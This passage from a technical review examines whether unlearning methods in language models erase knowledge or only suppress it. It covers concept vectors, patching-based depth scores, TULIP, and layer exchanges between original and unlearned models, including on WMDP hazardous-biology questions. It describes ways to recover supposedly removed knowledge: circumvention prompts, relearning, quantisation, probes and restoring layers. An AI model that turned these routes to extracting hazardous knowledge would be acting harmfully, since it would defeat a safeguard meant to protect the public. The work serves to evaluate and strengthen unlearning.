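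Evidence about the vectors themselves comes from Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, which shares its lead author with the restoration study and first appeared a few months before it. They looked for "concept vectors", single value vectors that hold recognisable knowledge of one concept, among the 352,256 value vectors in each of the same two models. The search had three steps:

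- They multiplied each vector by the output matrix, as the logit lens does with a hidden state, and listed the 200 tokens with the highest scores.
- GPT-4 rated how clearly each list pointed to a single topic, and the researchers reviewed the best ones by hand. One vector in layer 20 of LLaMA has "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "Ministry" near the top of its list.
- They added random noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers about its concept changed much more than its answers about other concepts.

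The last step removed 19% of the candidates in LLaMA and 27% in OLMo. The 285 that passed make up a benchmark called ConceptVectors, and they lie in layers 12 to 27 of LLaMA and 8 to 28 of OLMo.

Gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO and NPO left these vectors almost unchanged. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors was 0.999, and in LLaMA the sets of top tokens were about 98% the same. The vectors' coefficients changed more. On questions about ten concepts in LLaMA, the average coefficient of the relevant vector was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Most of the prompts Hong, Yu and colleagues used that were designed to get around the unlearning raised the coefficients again, in several cases above 2.50.

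These measurements also make it unlikely that unlearning erased a vector whose coefficient was also zero. The coefficients stayed well above zero, so if unlearning had erased the vectors, restoring them should have visibly changed the logits.

They also make it harder to conclude that the late coefficients are where the facts are suppressed. None of the 285 concept vectors is in the last three layers, where restoring coefficients worked best. The score of 0.8 came from restoring the coefficients of other value vectors, which may only turn an answer already in the stream into words. Changes in the concept vectors' coefficients don't seem to explain everything either. Gradient difference lowered the coefficient by only 14%, but in the benchmark's main test the same method changed LLaMA's answers about the forgotten concepts almost completely. Their overlap with the original answers fell to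 0.13, where 1 means identical.

A procedure called Needle shows more clearly how much one vector matters. It adds noise to a single concept vector and combines this with a little fine-tuning. In LLaMA, the overlap fell to 0.53 for questions about the concept and stayed at 0.95 for other questions. Damaging a randomly chosen vector left the answers about the concept nearly unchanged. Hong, Yu and colleagues had selected the concept vectors for having this kind of effect, so the result doesn't show how models store knowledge in general. They note that attention layers may also store facts, and that many concepts may have no vector of their own.

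### Methods that do change the value vectors

Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model leaves the value vectors intact, but some other methods change them considerably. MEMIT, an editing method that rewrites facts in selected MLP layers, lowered the cosine similarity to between 0.90 and 0.96 when Hong, Yu and colleagues adapted it to remove knowledge. Standard RMU, which trains the same layers regardless of the concept, left it at 0.999. Directing RMU at the layer containing the concept vector and the two layers before it lowered the similarity to about 0.92.

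They also ran a version of NPO that trained only the value vectors, in every layer. It changed the answers about the target concepts nearly as much as unrestricted NPO did (in LLaMA, an overlap of 0.25 compared with 0.20). The concept vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the originals. Only the value vectors differ from the original model, so restoring all of them would recover it and give a KRS of exactly 1. The forgetting must come from many small changes to value vectors, which alter the residual stream and therefore the coefficients in later layers.

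A cosine similarity of 0.999 is therefore poor evidence that a change has no effect. In the restoration study, Hong and colleagues left out the output matrix and the normalisation layers because the similarity there was above 0.999, though they conceded that even such small changes might have some effect.

### Evidence from choosing what to train

The account based on coefficients fits results on which weights are best to train for unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) reports that training the value-vector matrices tends to harm general performance while contributing little to the unlearning, and that the most effective targets were the matrices that compute the coefficients. The proposed reason is that only these matrices can switch a neuron off, and that further training can't easily revive a neuron that is off because no gradient reaches its weights. The weights that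 are best to change on purpose may differ from those that an unrestricted method relies on.

The evidence for the last layers is more mixed. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that, in classification networks, adjusting only the final classifier can bring accuracy on the forgotten class close to zero. But the features before the classifier still contain enough information for a simple probe to restore nearly the original accuracy.

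In language models, *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found large gradients in the final layers during unlearning, which is consistent with a change concentrated there. But training only the last two layers gave poor results, and the proposed method excludes them. If only late coefficients mattered, changing the weights just before the output should have worked better. The comparison isn't exact, because the paper's method was designed for unlearning that survives further training, while Hong and colleagues studied why ordinary unlearning seems to succeed.

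Patching results can also be a poor guide to where fine-tuning works best. *Behemoth* (2026) trained models on invented facts and looked for the layers that mattered in recalling them. Patching attention outputs restored the right answer only when it was done in the first block. That was also the best place to apply ROME, a method for editing single facts, but fine-tuning worked better in the final blocks, where it changed the targeted facts just as reliably and did less damage to other facts.

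## Measuring depth against a model that never learned the data

Comparing an unlearned model with the original shows that it has changed, but not whether it has changed enough. A retrained model provides a reference for judging this. It starts from the same weights as the original did and trains on the same data minus the forget set, so its hidden states show what the network computes when it has never learned that set. If the unlearned model's hidden states are no more useful for answering forget-set questions than the retrained model's, the knowledge is missing from them. If they are as useful as the original's until the last few layers, unlearning has acted only near the output.

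### Why tests for leftover knowledge need a control

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used trained probes to look for knowledge that remained after unlearning. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new output matrix on 80% of the forget set to generate whole answers from that layer's hidden states, then tested it on the other 20%. In one example, a LLaMA2-7B model that had unlearned a set of news articles through NPO gave the wrong year for a party (2004), while the probe at layer 28 gave the right one (2005). On TOFU, almost every unlearning method left more recoverable information in the hidden states than in the output.

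The probes were compared with the original model and with the unlearned model's own output, but not with a model retrained without the forget set. A probe trained on most of the forget set may answer some of the remaining questions using what it learned there, or by guessing well. Only running the same probe on a retrained model would show how often that happens.

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, took image-classification networks that had unlearned one class, gave each a new final classifier, and trained only that classifier on 2% of the data. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten class recovered to more than 82%. But a network retrained without that class reached 41% after the same treatment, so only the accuracy above 41% is evidence of leftover knowledge.

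Jeon and colleagues built a layer-by-layer score on this idea, the Information Difference Index. At each layer they estimate I, the amount of information that the features carry about whether an image belongs to the forget set, and then compute

IDI = Σ (I(unlearned) − I(retrained)) / Σ (I(original) − I(retrained))

where the sums run over the layers. The original network scores 1 and the retrained one 0. A network in which they altered only the last layer also scores 1, although it came close to the retrained network on the usual output tests.

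With language models, researchers can patch hidden states from one model into another instead of estimating information. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced the technique to find which step of a computation improves when fine-tuning makes Llama-7B better at tracking objects in a text. Patching is simplest when the models share initial weights, as in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of models trained on contradictory biographies, whose two models differ only in whether they saw the contradictions. For models that share no training, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) first fits a rotation that maps one model's hidden states onto the other's.

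TOFU's original and retrained models both come from the same pretrained model, so their states are compatible. A model retrained from random weights without texts on, say, virology would probably need such a rotation first. This makes it even harder to extend the method to knowledge from pretraining.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues used patching between models to define the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). They split the correct answer to each forget-set question into a lead-in and the part that states the fact, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in" and "Seoul, South Korea". They feed the model the question and the correct answer, and record the log-probability of each token of the fact, given the correct tokens before it. They patch only into the original model, at the positions from which it predicts the fact, in two stages.

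- **Stage 1** replaces the residual stream after layer l with the retrained model's. The average drop in log-probability, Rₗ, shows how much that layer's state normally contributes that a model without the knowledge cannot supply. Layers where Rₗ is above 0.05 count as knowledge-encoding.
- **Stage 2** does the same with the unlearned model's residual stream, which gives a drop Uₗ.

The score for one question is a weighted average of the ratio Uₗ/Rₗ over the knowledge-encoding layers:

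UDS = Σ Rₗ · clip(Uₗ/Rₗ, 0, 1) / Σ Rₗ

where the clip raises negative ratios to 0 and lowers ratios above 1 to 1. The weights Rₗ make a layer count for more if the missing knowledge matters more there. The model's score is the average over all questions. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model's states serve the original model as well as its own do, and 1 means that they are as uninformative as the retrained model's.

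Stage 2 tests whether all the changes unlearning made up to layer l are enough to cause the forgetting. The score is therefore higher if the damage begins in an early layer.

The Varga model shows this. Give it 16 layers and suppose that its retrained version has never read about Varga, so that the layer-4 head carries nothing about her. Logits can stand in for log-probabilities. Patching the retrained state into the original at any layer from 4 onwards costs "Trieste" all 6 of its points. Patching before layer 4 costs nothing, because the original's own head then fetches her identity from earlier in the prompt. Now compare two ways of unlearning that both leave "Trieste" with 2 points at the output:

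| What unlearning does | Points lost when patching layers 4–11 | Points lost when patching layers 12–16 | UDS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakens the layer-4 head | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Makes layer 12 subtract 4 points from "Trieste" | 0 | 4 | 0.26 |

Both models answer "Vienna" with the same logits, so no output test could distinguish them. Unlike the single score, the layer-by-layer losses show which layer is responsible in this simple case, because they jump where the change first appears.

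### A worked example, and what the logit lens gets wrong

Lee and colleagues give the layer-by-layer figures for one question about an author who writes "historical fiction". The unlearned model is a 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B that they trained with DPO to prefer a refusal (they call this version IdkDPO). They list every second layer:

| Layer | Loss with the retrained state (R) | Loss with the unlearned state (U) | Ratio after clipping | Same ratio by logit lens |
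| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 | 1 |
| 15 (last) | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

The weighted losses with the unlearned state add up to 0 + 0.039 + 0.088 + 0.299 + 0.436 = 0.862, and those with the retrained state add up to 4.249. Dividing the first sum by the second gives 0.203. With all the layers included, the score is 0.209, so most of the knowledge is still in the unlearned model.

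The same calculation with the logit lens, using the original model's output matrix, gives 0.801, which suggests that the knowledge is mostly gone. Lee and colleagues propose that unlearning has rotated or distorted the hidden states, so the fixed output matrix cannot decode them even though the original model's remaining layers can.

The figures support this. At layer 13, the unlearned state looks worse than the retrained one through the lens, but the original model's last two layers turn it into nearly the right prediction. The loss is 0.299 when those layers receive the unlearned state and 1.299 when they receive the retrained one. They could fetch the fact from other positions in the prompt in both cases, so the difference must come from the state itself.

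The last row is a reason for some caution about the example. Only normalisation and the output matrix come after the final layer, so patching there more or less reproduces the unlearned model's prediction. A loss of 0.436 means that this model still gives each token of "historical fiction" about 65% of the probability that the original did. The output therefore still shows most of the knowledge when the model is given the words leading up to the fact. A model trained to refuse does so at the first word of its answer, but the score is measured only from several words later. The score can show that the fact survived, but not which layers make the model refuse.

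The same problem affects a comparison of question types. Lee and colleagues scored a model that had learned to answer "I don't know" without DPO:

| What the answer contains | Questions | Mean UDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| Biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| Description | 162 | 0.042 |
| Title of a book | 88 | 0.038 |
| Name of a person | 15 | 0.025 |

They suggest that "I don't know" works as a denial of a yes-or-no answer and so changes deeper layers, whereas it has no relation in meaning to a name or a title. A simpler explanation is that "yes" is the first word of the answer, where the model has learned to start its refusal, while names and titles usually come after a lead-in that the researchers supplied. Asking the yes-or-no questions with a lead-in such as "The answer is", or measuring the other types at the first word, could separate the two explanations.

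### How well the score detects knowledge

Lee and colleagues tested the score on 60 models whose training data was known. The data included the forget set for 30 of the models and left it out for the other 30. They checked how well each of 20 measures separated the two groups, and report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a measure correctly ranks two models picked at random, one from each group. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

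They then took 150 unlearned models, from eight methods with various settings, and altered them in two ways. Quantisation stored each weight with only four bits, and relearning trained the model on the forget set for one pass. A stable measure should hardly change under quantisation, and under relearning it should change only as much as it does for the retrained model. The ideal value in both columns below is 1. Each measure's results cover only models that had kept at least 80% of their general performance and that the measure classified as unlearned.

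| Measure | AUC | Stability under quantisation | Stability under relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio (output only) | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

The truth ratio compares the probability of the correct answer with that of similar wrong ones. The logit lens, Fisher information and CKA all used the same retrained model as the UDS, so the lack of a reference doesn't explain their weaker results. CKA measured how far the unlearned model's states had moved from the original's towards the retrained model's, but it did little better than guessing. Similar geometry is evidently a poor sign of similar knowledge, which also weakens the case for inferring erasure from CKA curves alone.

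The UDS's lead over the next-best metric is less certain, because with 30 models in each group, the difference between 0.971 and 0.947 could be chance. The 60 models also differ in what they were taught, not in how they unlearned it, so the AUC does not directly show how well the UDS handles the distorted states that unlearning leaves behind. The "historical fiction" example suggests that the UDS handles them better than the lens does, but it covers only one question.

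Another check used models trained without part of the forget set. A 1B model scored 0.153 when 10% of the set was left out and 0.496 when half was left out. For 8B models, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455. The score is therefore close to the share of knowledge that is missing, at least when the model never learned that knowledge.

A UDS of 0.77 best separated the two groups of 30. Lee and colleagues also chose the best setting of each unlearning method using criteria other than UDS, then computed its UDS. Only two of the eight methods scored above 0.77. They were UNDIAL (0.871), which trains the model towards its own predictions with the right token made less likely, and AltPO (0.816), which trains it to prefer plausible wrong answers. SimNPO scored 0.739, RMU 0.667, NPO 0.619 and gradient difference 0.515.

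These figures depend on the settings as well as the method. Raising NPO's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 added 0.199 to its score, enough to pass the threshold. NPO's depth therefore can't be described without giving the learning rate, which is consistent with what Xu and colleagues found about reversibility.

### What the score leaves out

Lee and colleagues also tried patching at four points inside each layer. Patching the full residual stream after the layer caused the largest losses at every depth, by a margin that grew in the later layers. They took this as a reason to patch the stream. The result is expected, because the stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, while the output of a single attention or MLP component contains only that component's addition. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the facts are stored in attention or in the MLPs, and the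 UDS can't be used to attribute the forgetting to either.

If no retrained model exists, a developer can run Stage 2 alone and average the losses over all layers and questions. For the 150 unlearned models, this gave almost the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. One reason for the close agreement is that all 150 came from the same original model and had the same forget set, so Stage 1 contributed the same figures to every score. Without Stage 1, the result lacks a reference scale, so a developer could tell which of two models had forgotten more, but not whether either had forgotten enough.

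Clipping hides the opposite error, because the ratio counts as 1 even when patching in the unlearned state does more harm than patching in the retrained one. A model with scrambled hidden states can then get the same score as a model that has lost the knowledge. RMU is a concern here, because the score would count the effect of its random vector as erasure, although blocking that vector brings some of the knowledge back. Lee and colleagues recommend checking general performance alongside the UDS, but RMU is designed to preserve general performance. Jeon and colleagues' index has no clipping and goes below 0 in such cases. One of their image networks scored −0.349, meaning that its features held less information about the forgotten class than a retrained network's.

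The evidence so far comes from TOFU, and the main tests used a model with one billion parameters. The facts are short phrases that follow a fixed lead-in. It is unclear how the score would work for knowledge that spans several sentences, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure.

### Where the original model forms its answers

The UDS always patches into a model that has learned the facts. If the answer survives a patch, the knowledge may have come from the patched state or from the later layers. Stage 1 controls for this, but only on average and as far as the retrained state is a fair comparison. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) patches in the other direction, into a retrained model that never saw the forget set. That model's later layers have no knowledge of the facts, so any answer it gains must come from the patched state.

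They used Llama-3.1-8B and questions about ten TOFU authors. For each token of each correct answer, they gave the retrained model the question and the preceding tokens, replaced its hidden state at the last position with the original model's state from the same layer, and let the remaining layers predict the token. Without the patch, the retrained model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, since many words in an answer follow from grammar or the question. With the patch, it predicted all of them, a gain of 39 percentage points.

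How early the patch starts to work is more informative than the 100%, which would mean little by itself because patching after the last layer copies the original model's answer. Kim and colleagues define a token's formation–readout boundary as the earliest layer at which the patch succeeds and after which it succeeds at every later layer. The original model is still forming the answer up to this boundary. The remaining layers only read the answer out, which a model that never learned the fact can do equally well.

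The boundary between formation and readout varied widely across the tokens that the retrained model could not predict unaided, so no single layer separates the two for a whole forget set, or even for one answer.

For tokens with an early boundary, this supports the earlier objection that restoring MLP coefficients in the last few layers may only bring back an answer that the original model had already formed. But the boundary only marks the point at which the answer has reached the last position in the original model, possibly after an attention head has copied it from the author's name. It doesn't show where the fact is stored, or where NPO or any other method makes its changes.

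### Unlearning at the boundary

Kim and colleagues turned the finding into an unlearning method, also called TULIP. Since a developer usually has no retrained model, they estimate the boundary with the logit lens, as the earliest layer from which the correct token stays at the top of the list. When they checked the estimate against the true boundary, the plain lens did better than two lenses that need training. At the estimated boundary, the method minimises

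L(forget) = cos²(h, w)

where h is the normalised hidden state and w is the row of the output matrix that belongs to the correct token. The loss is 0 when the two are perpendicular, so that the state no longer raises that token's logit. Gradients reach only the layers up to the boundary. A second term keeps the hidden states on retain-set text close to the original's at every layer.

Kim and colleagues judged forgetting by the TOFU test in which 1 means that the unlearned model is indistinguishable from the retrained one. They repeated it after rewording the questions and after reducing the precision of the weights. One of the methods they compared, LUNAR, moves hidden states towards those of prompts that the model already refuses. These are the averages over three runs for ten authors:

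| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

TULIP also kept the model's general performance at 0.94, the level of the retrained model. But LUNAR outperformed it on a 3B model with 20 authors to forget, scoring 0.37 to TULIP's 0.16.

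Some wrong answers from the model unlearned with TULIP match the retrained model's exactly. Asked for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, both give "Anaya Jehangir" instead of "Hina Ameen". One would expect this if the readout still works and falls back on the next most plausible name. Such matches aren't unique to TULIP. For an author born in Tokyo, the models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO also give the retrained model's answer.

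Two further experiments tested whether the location matters. When Kim and colleagues applied the same loss at one fixed layer for every token, the best layer was near the second-to-last, but it still did worse than using each token's own boundary. When they moved the loss a fixed number of layers before or after each boundary, forgetting got worse in both directions. They suggest that later layers can rebuild the answer when the loss is applied earlier, and that applying it later disturbs layers that other predictions need.

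Moving the losses of other methods to each token's boundary improved those methods too. On the forgetting test, NPO rose from 0.394 to 0.545 and RMU from 0.088 to 0.394. Each comparison rests on a single run, with the same random seed that Kim and colleagues used to choose their settings.

The results on hazardous knowledge are harder to interpret. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.7% to 37.0%, while RMU lowered it only to 45.2%. But Li and colleagues, who designed RMU, had reported 31.2% with a much smaller loss of general knowledge. Kim and colleagues used retain texts on closely related biology, which makes the task harder for every method. They also searched only layers 20 to 25 for RMU's best layer, whereas Li and colleagues had used layer 7. The comparison may therefore understate what RMU can do.

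TULIP's success doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the hidden states. Its loss removes exactly what the logit lens measures, and the "historical fiction" example shows that later layers can use an answer the lens no longer detects. The forgetting test measures only outputs. The fall from 0.89 to 0.30 with 4-bit weights is also a reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone, and Kim and colleagues suspect that a change along a single direction is too small to survive the rounding. Patching the unlearned model's states into the retrained model would be a direct check. If the retrained model then produced "Hina Ameen", the name must have come from those states.

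## Exchanging whole layers between the original and the unlearned model

The Unlearning Depth Score patches hidden states only at the positions from which the model predicts the fact. Patching every position at once instead amounts to exchanging the weights of whole layers. Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, did this with three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. They then exchanged shorter runs of layers to find which changes the forgetting depends on.

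### Why patching the whole residual stream exchanges layers

Both models read the same prompt. After layer l, Sharma and Trivedi replace the unlearned model's residual stream with the original's at every token position, and the unlearned model's remaining layers produce the answer. Those layers have no other source of information about the prompt. Their attention heads and MLPs read only the residual stream that reaches them, so nothing that the unlearned model's first l layers computed survives. The output is exactly that of a hybrid model:

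original layers 1 … l, then unlearned layers l+1 … 32

If some positions kept their unlearned states, later attention heads could copy information from them, and the result would no longer match the hybrid's.

Sun and colleagues use activation patching to find where information takes effect, and weight copying to find where it comes from. When the patch covers the whole residual stream, the two are the same experiment. That experiment is coarse, because a patch at layer 6 restores the first six layers together and can't show which of them matters.

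### Three unlearned models

Sharma and Trivedi count layers from 1, so the three layers that RMU trained, numbered 5 to 7 in the earlier discussion of hidden states, are layers 6 to 8 here. SimNPO trained all 32 layers.

The third method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), comes from Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. It trains the model to write about a hazardous topic as a novice would. For a passage x from the forget set, the target is

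P(erased) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η

where P(x) is the original model's probability for the passage, the two conditional probabilities are those it assigns after an introduction describing the writer as a novice or an expert, and η sets the strength of the effect. Words that an expert would be more likely to use become less probable. A second loss term keeps the output on other text close to the original's, and a third keeps the model fluent on the erased topic.

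ELM leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a small trainable correction, called a low-rank adapter, to each. Gandikota and colleagues put the adapters in layers 5 to 8 because earlier research had located factual knowledge in the early and middle layers, and because this range gave the best results of those they tried.

These are the models' scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives 0.25:

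| Model | Layers changed | Accuracy on all 1,273 questions | Accuracy on the 100 used in the layer sweep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | none | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| RMU | 6–8 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| ELM | 5–8 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SimNPO | 1–32 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

The SimNPO model has lost only about half of the accuracy it could lose. Fan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 0.26 for it on the same questions, so either the published model or the scoring method must differ from theirs. Either way, there is less forgetting to locate in the SimNPO model than in the other two.

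### The layer sweep

In the sweep, Sharma and Trivedi patched the stream at one layer at a time and recorded the accuracy. They also scored each hybrid on 60 MMLU questions to check that a rise on the biology questions was not simply a rise in general ability. For RMU and ELM, they tested only the layers around the edit. From layer 8 onwards, the hybrid has no edited layers, so it is the original model.

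With RMU, accuracy returned to the original level once the first six layers came from the original model, even though two edited layers still ran after them. ELM recovered more gradually and needed almost all of its edited layers replaced. On the full set of questions, a hybrid that kept only ELM's layer 8 scored 0.63. SimNPO's accuracy climbed slowly, reached the original level between layers 11 and 13, and stayed there.

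MMLU accuracy stayed flat for RMU, rose slightly for ELM and hardly moved for SimNPO. However, Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO lowers MMLU accuracy from 59% to 48%, and patching at the last layer must restore all of the lost accuracy. With 60 questions, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the control could easily miss an 11-point rise. Some of SimNPO's recovery on the biology questions may therefore be a recovery of general ability. This is less of a concern for RMU, which reduces general ability very little.

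### Why a recovery does not give a location

The sweep alone doesn't establish that RMU acts at layer 6, and Sharma and Trivedi warn against this kind of inference. If patching at layer l restores the old behaviour, the relevant changes may all lie in the first l layers, or later layers may also contain relevant changes that are too weak to override a hidden state from the original model. To distinguish these cases, they run the experiment in reverse, combining the unlearned model's first l layers with the original's remaining ones. If the forgetting lies in the first l layers, the hybrid should show it too.

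Three versions of the Varga model show how the two directions can disagree. In the first version below, unlearning weakens only the layer-4 head. The other two versions are the variants used earlier to illustrate necessity and sufficiency, with the second redundant head in layer 6.

| What unlearning changed | Original layers needed to bring back "Trieste" | Unlearned layers needed to produce "Vienna" |
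| --- | --- | --- |
| The layer-4 head | first 4 | first 4 |
| Two heads that do the same job, in layers 4 and 6 | first 4 | first 6 |
| The layer-4 head and the layer-9 value vector | first 9 | first 4 |

The sweep from the original side gives the right answer only in the first row. In the second row, it stops at layer 4 and misses the change in layer 6, because one intact head is enough to produce "Trieste". In the third row, it continues to layer 9, although the change in layer 4 alone would have caused the forgetting.

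Sharma and Trivedi judge from this test that unlearning is approximately localised in RMU and ELM. SimNPO resembles the second row. Restoring the first 11 to 13 original layers is enough to undo the forgetting, but causing it in the original model takes the first 16 unlearned layers. The gap between these two layer counts can be much wider for other kinds of fine-tuning. Models trained on bad medical advice had also begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Replacing roughly the first 40% of their layers with the original's almost eliminated those answers, but making the original model give them took most of the fine-tuned layers.

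### Exchanging single layers in RMU

A sweep always restores layers in order, starting from the first. To separate the edited layers, Sharma and Trivedi exchanged them one at a time, now using all 1,273 questions. Since RMU changed only three layers, restoring one of them in the unlearned model gives the same hybrid as inserting the other two into the original. Their figures therefore cover all eight combinations:

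| Layers with RMU's weights | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 0.65 |
| Any one of the three | 0.64–0.66 |
| 7 and 8 (layer 6 restored) | 0.63 |
| 6 and 8 (layer 7 restored) | 0.62 |
| 6 and 7 (layer 8 restored) | 0.47 |
| 6, 7 and 8 (the RMU model) | 0.30 |

With this many questions the margin of error is below 3 percentage points, so the small differences among the first four rows mean little.

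Restoring either layer 6 or layer 7 alone in the RMU model brings back more than 90% of the lost accuracy, so the change in each layer is necessary for most of the forgetting. Restoring layer 8 alone brings back about half, so its change is necessary for about half of the forgetting. No single change is sufficient, because the original model answers as well as before when it receives any one of them. The changes in layers 6 and 7 together produce about half the forgetting, while either of them combined with the change in layer 8 produces almost none. Inserting all three necessarily produces the full effect, because it rebuilds the RMU model.

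Heimersheim and Nanda call this pattern an AND gate, in which an effect appears only if every input is present. Each test is misleading if used alone. Someone who only inserted single layers into the original model would conclude that none of them mattered. Someone who only restored layer 6 would conclude that the forgetting was there, or in layer 7 if they had restored that layer instead. The jump at layer 6 in the sweep comes partly from the order in which the layers were restored. If the sweep had started from the output end, accuracy would have reached 0.47 at layer 8 and the original level at layer 7, before layer 6 was restored.

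All three layers can help push the hidden state along RMU's random vector, and perhaps two of them together don't usually push it far enough to disturb the rest of the model. Measuring the length of the hidden state in each of the eight hybrids would test this explanation.

Ablation would not be a substitute for these exchanges. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the contributions of several components add up to a score that determines the output. If component i has weight β and activation a in the receiving run and a′ in the donor run, then patching it changes the score by β(a′ − a), whereas ablating it subtracts βa. Neither quantity bounds the other. Suppose three components each contribute −1 in the receiving run and +4 in the donor run, and the decision depends on the sign of the total. Patching any one of them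 moves the total from −3 to +2 and reverses the decision, while ablating any one moves the total only to −2 and leaves the decision unchanged.

### ELM and SimNPO

ELM's edit also works through several layers together. Inserting any single edited layer into the original model left accuracy at 0.62 to 0.65. Inserting layers 6 to 8 lowered it to 0.24, the same as inserting all four edited layers. Gandikota and colleagues also trained layer 5, and its weights changed, but adding it did not measurably lower accuracy on these questions any further.

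Restoring layers 6 and 7 in the ELM model brought accuracy back to 0.60, and restoring layers 7 and 8 brought it to 0.64. Sharma and Trivedi write that restoring a single layer can undo either RMU or ELM. Their figures show this for RMU, but their ELM figures come from restoring pairs of layers.

Hidden states alone would have given a different impression of ELM. Gandikota and colleagues found that on hazardous text, both RMU and ELM give hidden states in the early layers an abnormal length. This abnormality lasts to the end of the model in RMU but disappears by the middle layers in ELM. ELM's forgetting persists, even though all the layers after layer 8 come from the original model.

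In SimNPO the forgetting is spread over many more layers. These are the best results for runs of different lengths, compared with 0.46 for the unlearned model and 0.65 for the original:

| Exchange | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Restoring the best single layer | 0.55 |
| Restoring the best run of 4 layers | 0.62 |
| Restoring a run of 8 that starts at any of layers 6 to 11 | 0.62–0.64 |
| Inserting the most damaging run of 8 unlearned layers into the original | 0.57 |

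No short run of unlearned layers is enough to suppress the knowledge when copied into the original model. Even the most damaging eight-layer run produces less than half of the forgetting. But restoring eight original layers in the right region of the unlearned model undoes nearly all of the forgetting. Sharma and Trivedi estimate that the change spans roughly 8 to 10 layers.

The exchanges don't support a range as narrow as layers 5 to 10, where they had placed the changes with the most impact based on the sweep alone. Exchanging layers 11 to 18, the last of the successful eight-layer runs, leaves the first ten layers in their unlearned state, yet accuracy still returns to at least 0.62. The changes in layers 5 to 10 therefore cannot cause most of the forgetting without the changes in later layers. Measuring how much the weights changed in each layer might not have identified the right region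 either, since in the paper's other fine-tuned models the size of the change did not predict where the behaviour reverted.

The SimNPO results are also relevant to Hong and colleagues' conclusion that the last layers' MLP coefficients are mainly responsible for forgetting. A hybrid of the original's first 14 layers and the SimNPO model's last 18 scored 0.65 on the full set of questions, so the changes in those last 18 layers are not sufficient for the forgetting. They are hardly necessary either, because the first 16 unlearned layers produce the forgetting even when the original's last 16 follow them. If the same is true of the models that Hong and colleagues studied, restoring late coefficients worked because it brought in an answer that earlier layers had already formed. But they used other models and unlearning methods, and they measured free text, whereas a multiple-choice question requires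 only a single letter.

### Whether the original model supplies the answer

All these experiments put parts of the original model into the unlearned one. When this restores the answer, the unlearned model may still contain the knowledge, or the original parts may have supplied it. This problem is the reverse of the one Kim and colleagues avoided by patching into a model that had never learned the facts. Sharma and Trivedi acknowledge the problem and try several controls.

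In one experiment, the original model was given each question with its four options in a different order, so that the correct answer had a different letter. After the patch, the unlearned model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's version. The patch replaced the stream at every position, so the remaining layers could only respond to that version. They would choose the same letter whether the first layers had already computed the answer or had only encoded the question for later layers to answer. The result therefore doesn't establish Sharma and Trivedi's inference that the original's hidden states carry the answer.

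Patching only the last position or the last five is more informative. For RMU and ELM, this left accuracy at the unlearned level. It seems that after six or seven layers the original model has not yet moved a finished answer to the end of the prompt, and later layers still have to work it out from the question. Alternatively, the answer may already be there, but the disturbed hidden states at the other positions may prevent the model from using it.

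The single-layer exchanges provide better evidence. Restoring either layer 6 or layer 7 alone brings back nearly all the knowledge. If RMU had erased facts stored in layers 6 to 8, restoring one layer would bring back only the facts stored in that layer, so layers 6 and 7 would each have to have stored nearly all of them, which is unlikely. The knowledge is more probably stored elsewhere, perhaps in the 24 layers after the edit, which RMU did not change.

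Sharma and Trivedi also looked for knowledge without using the original model. They trained probes to read the correct answer letter from each model's hidden states. The probes were right 67% of the time on the original, 53% on SimNPO, 33% on RMU and 32% on ELM, compared with 25% for guessing. Probes that judged each option separately did better on the unlearned models, reaching 48% on RMU and 51% on ELM, so the choice of probe affects how much knowledge appears to remain. In another test, they adjusted the hidden states at one layer using only measurements of the unlearned model. This recovered part of the lost accuracy without harming MMLU performance, while random adjustments of the same size had no effect. Some of the knowledge must therefore have survived, though the test doesn't show how much.

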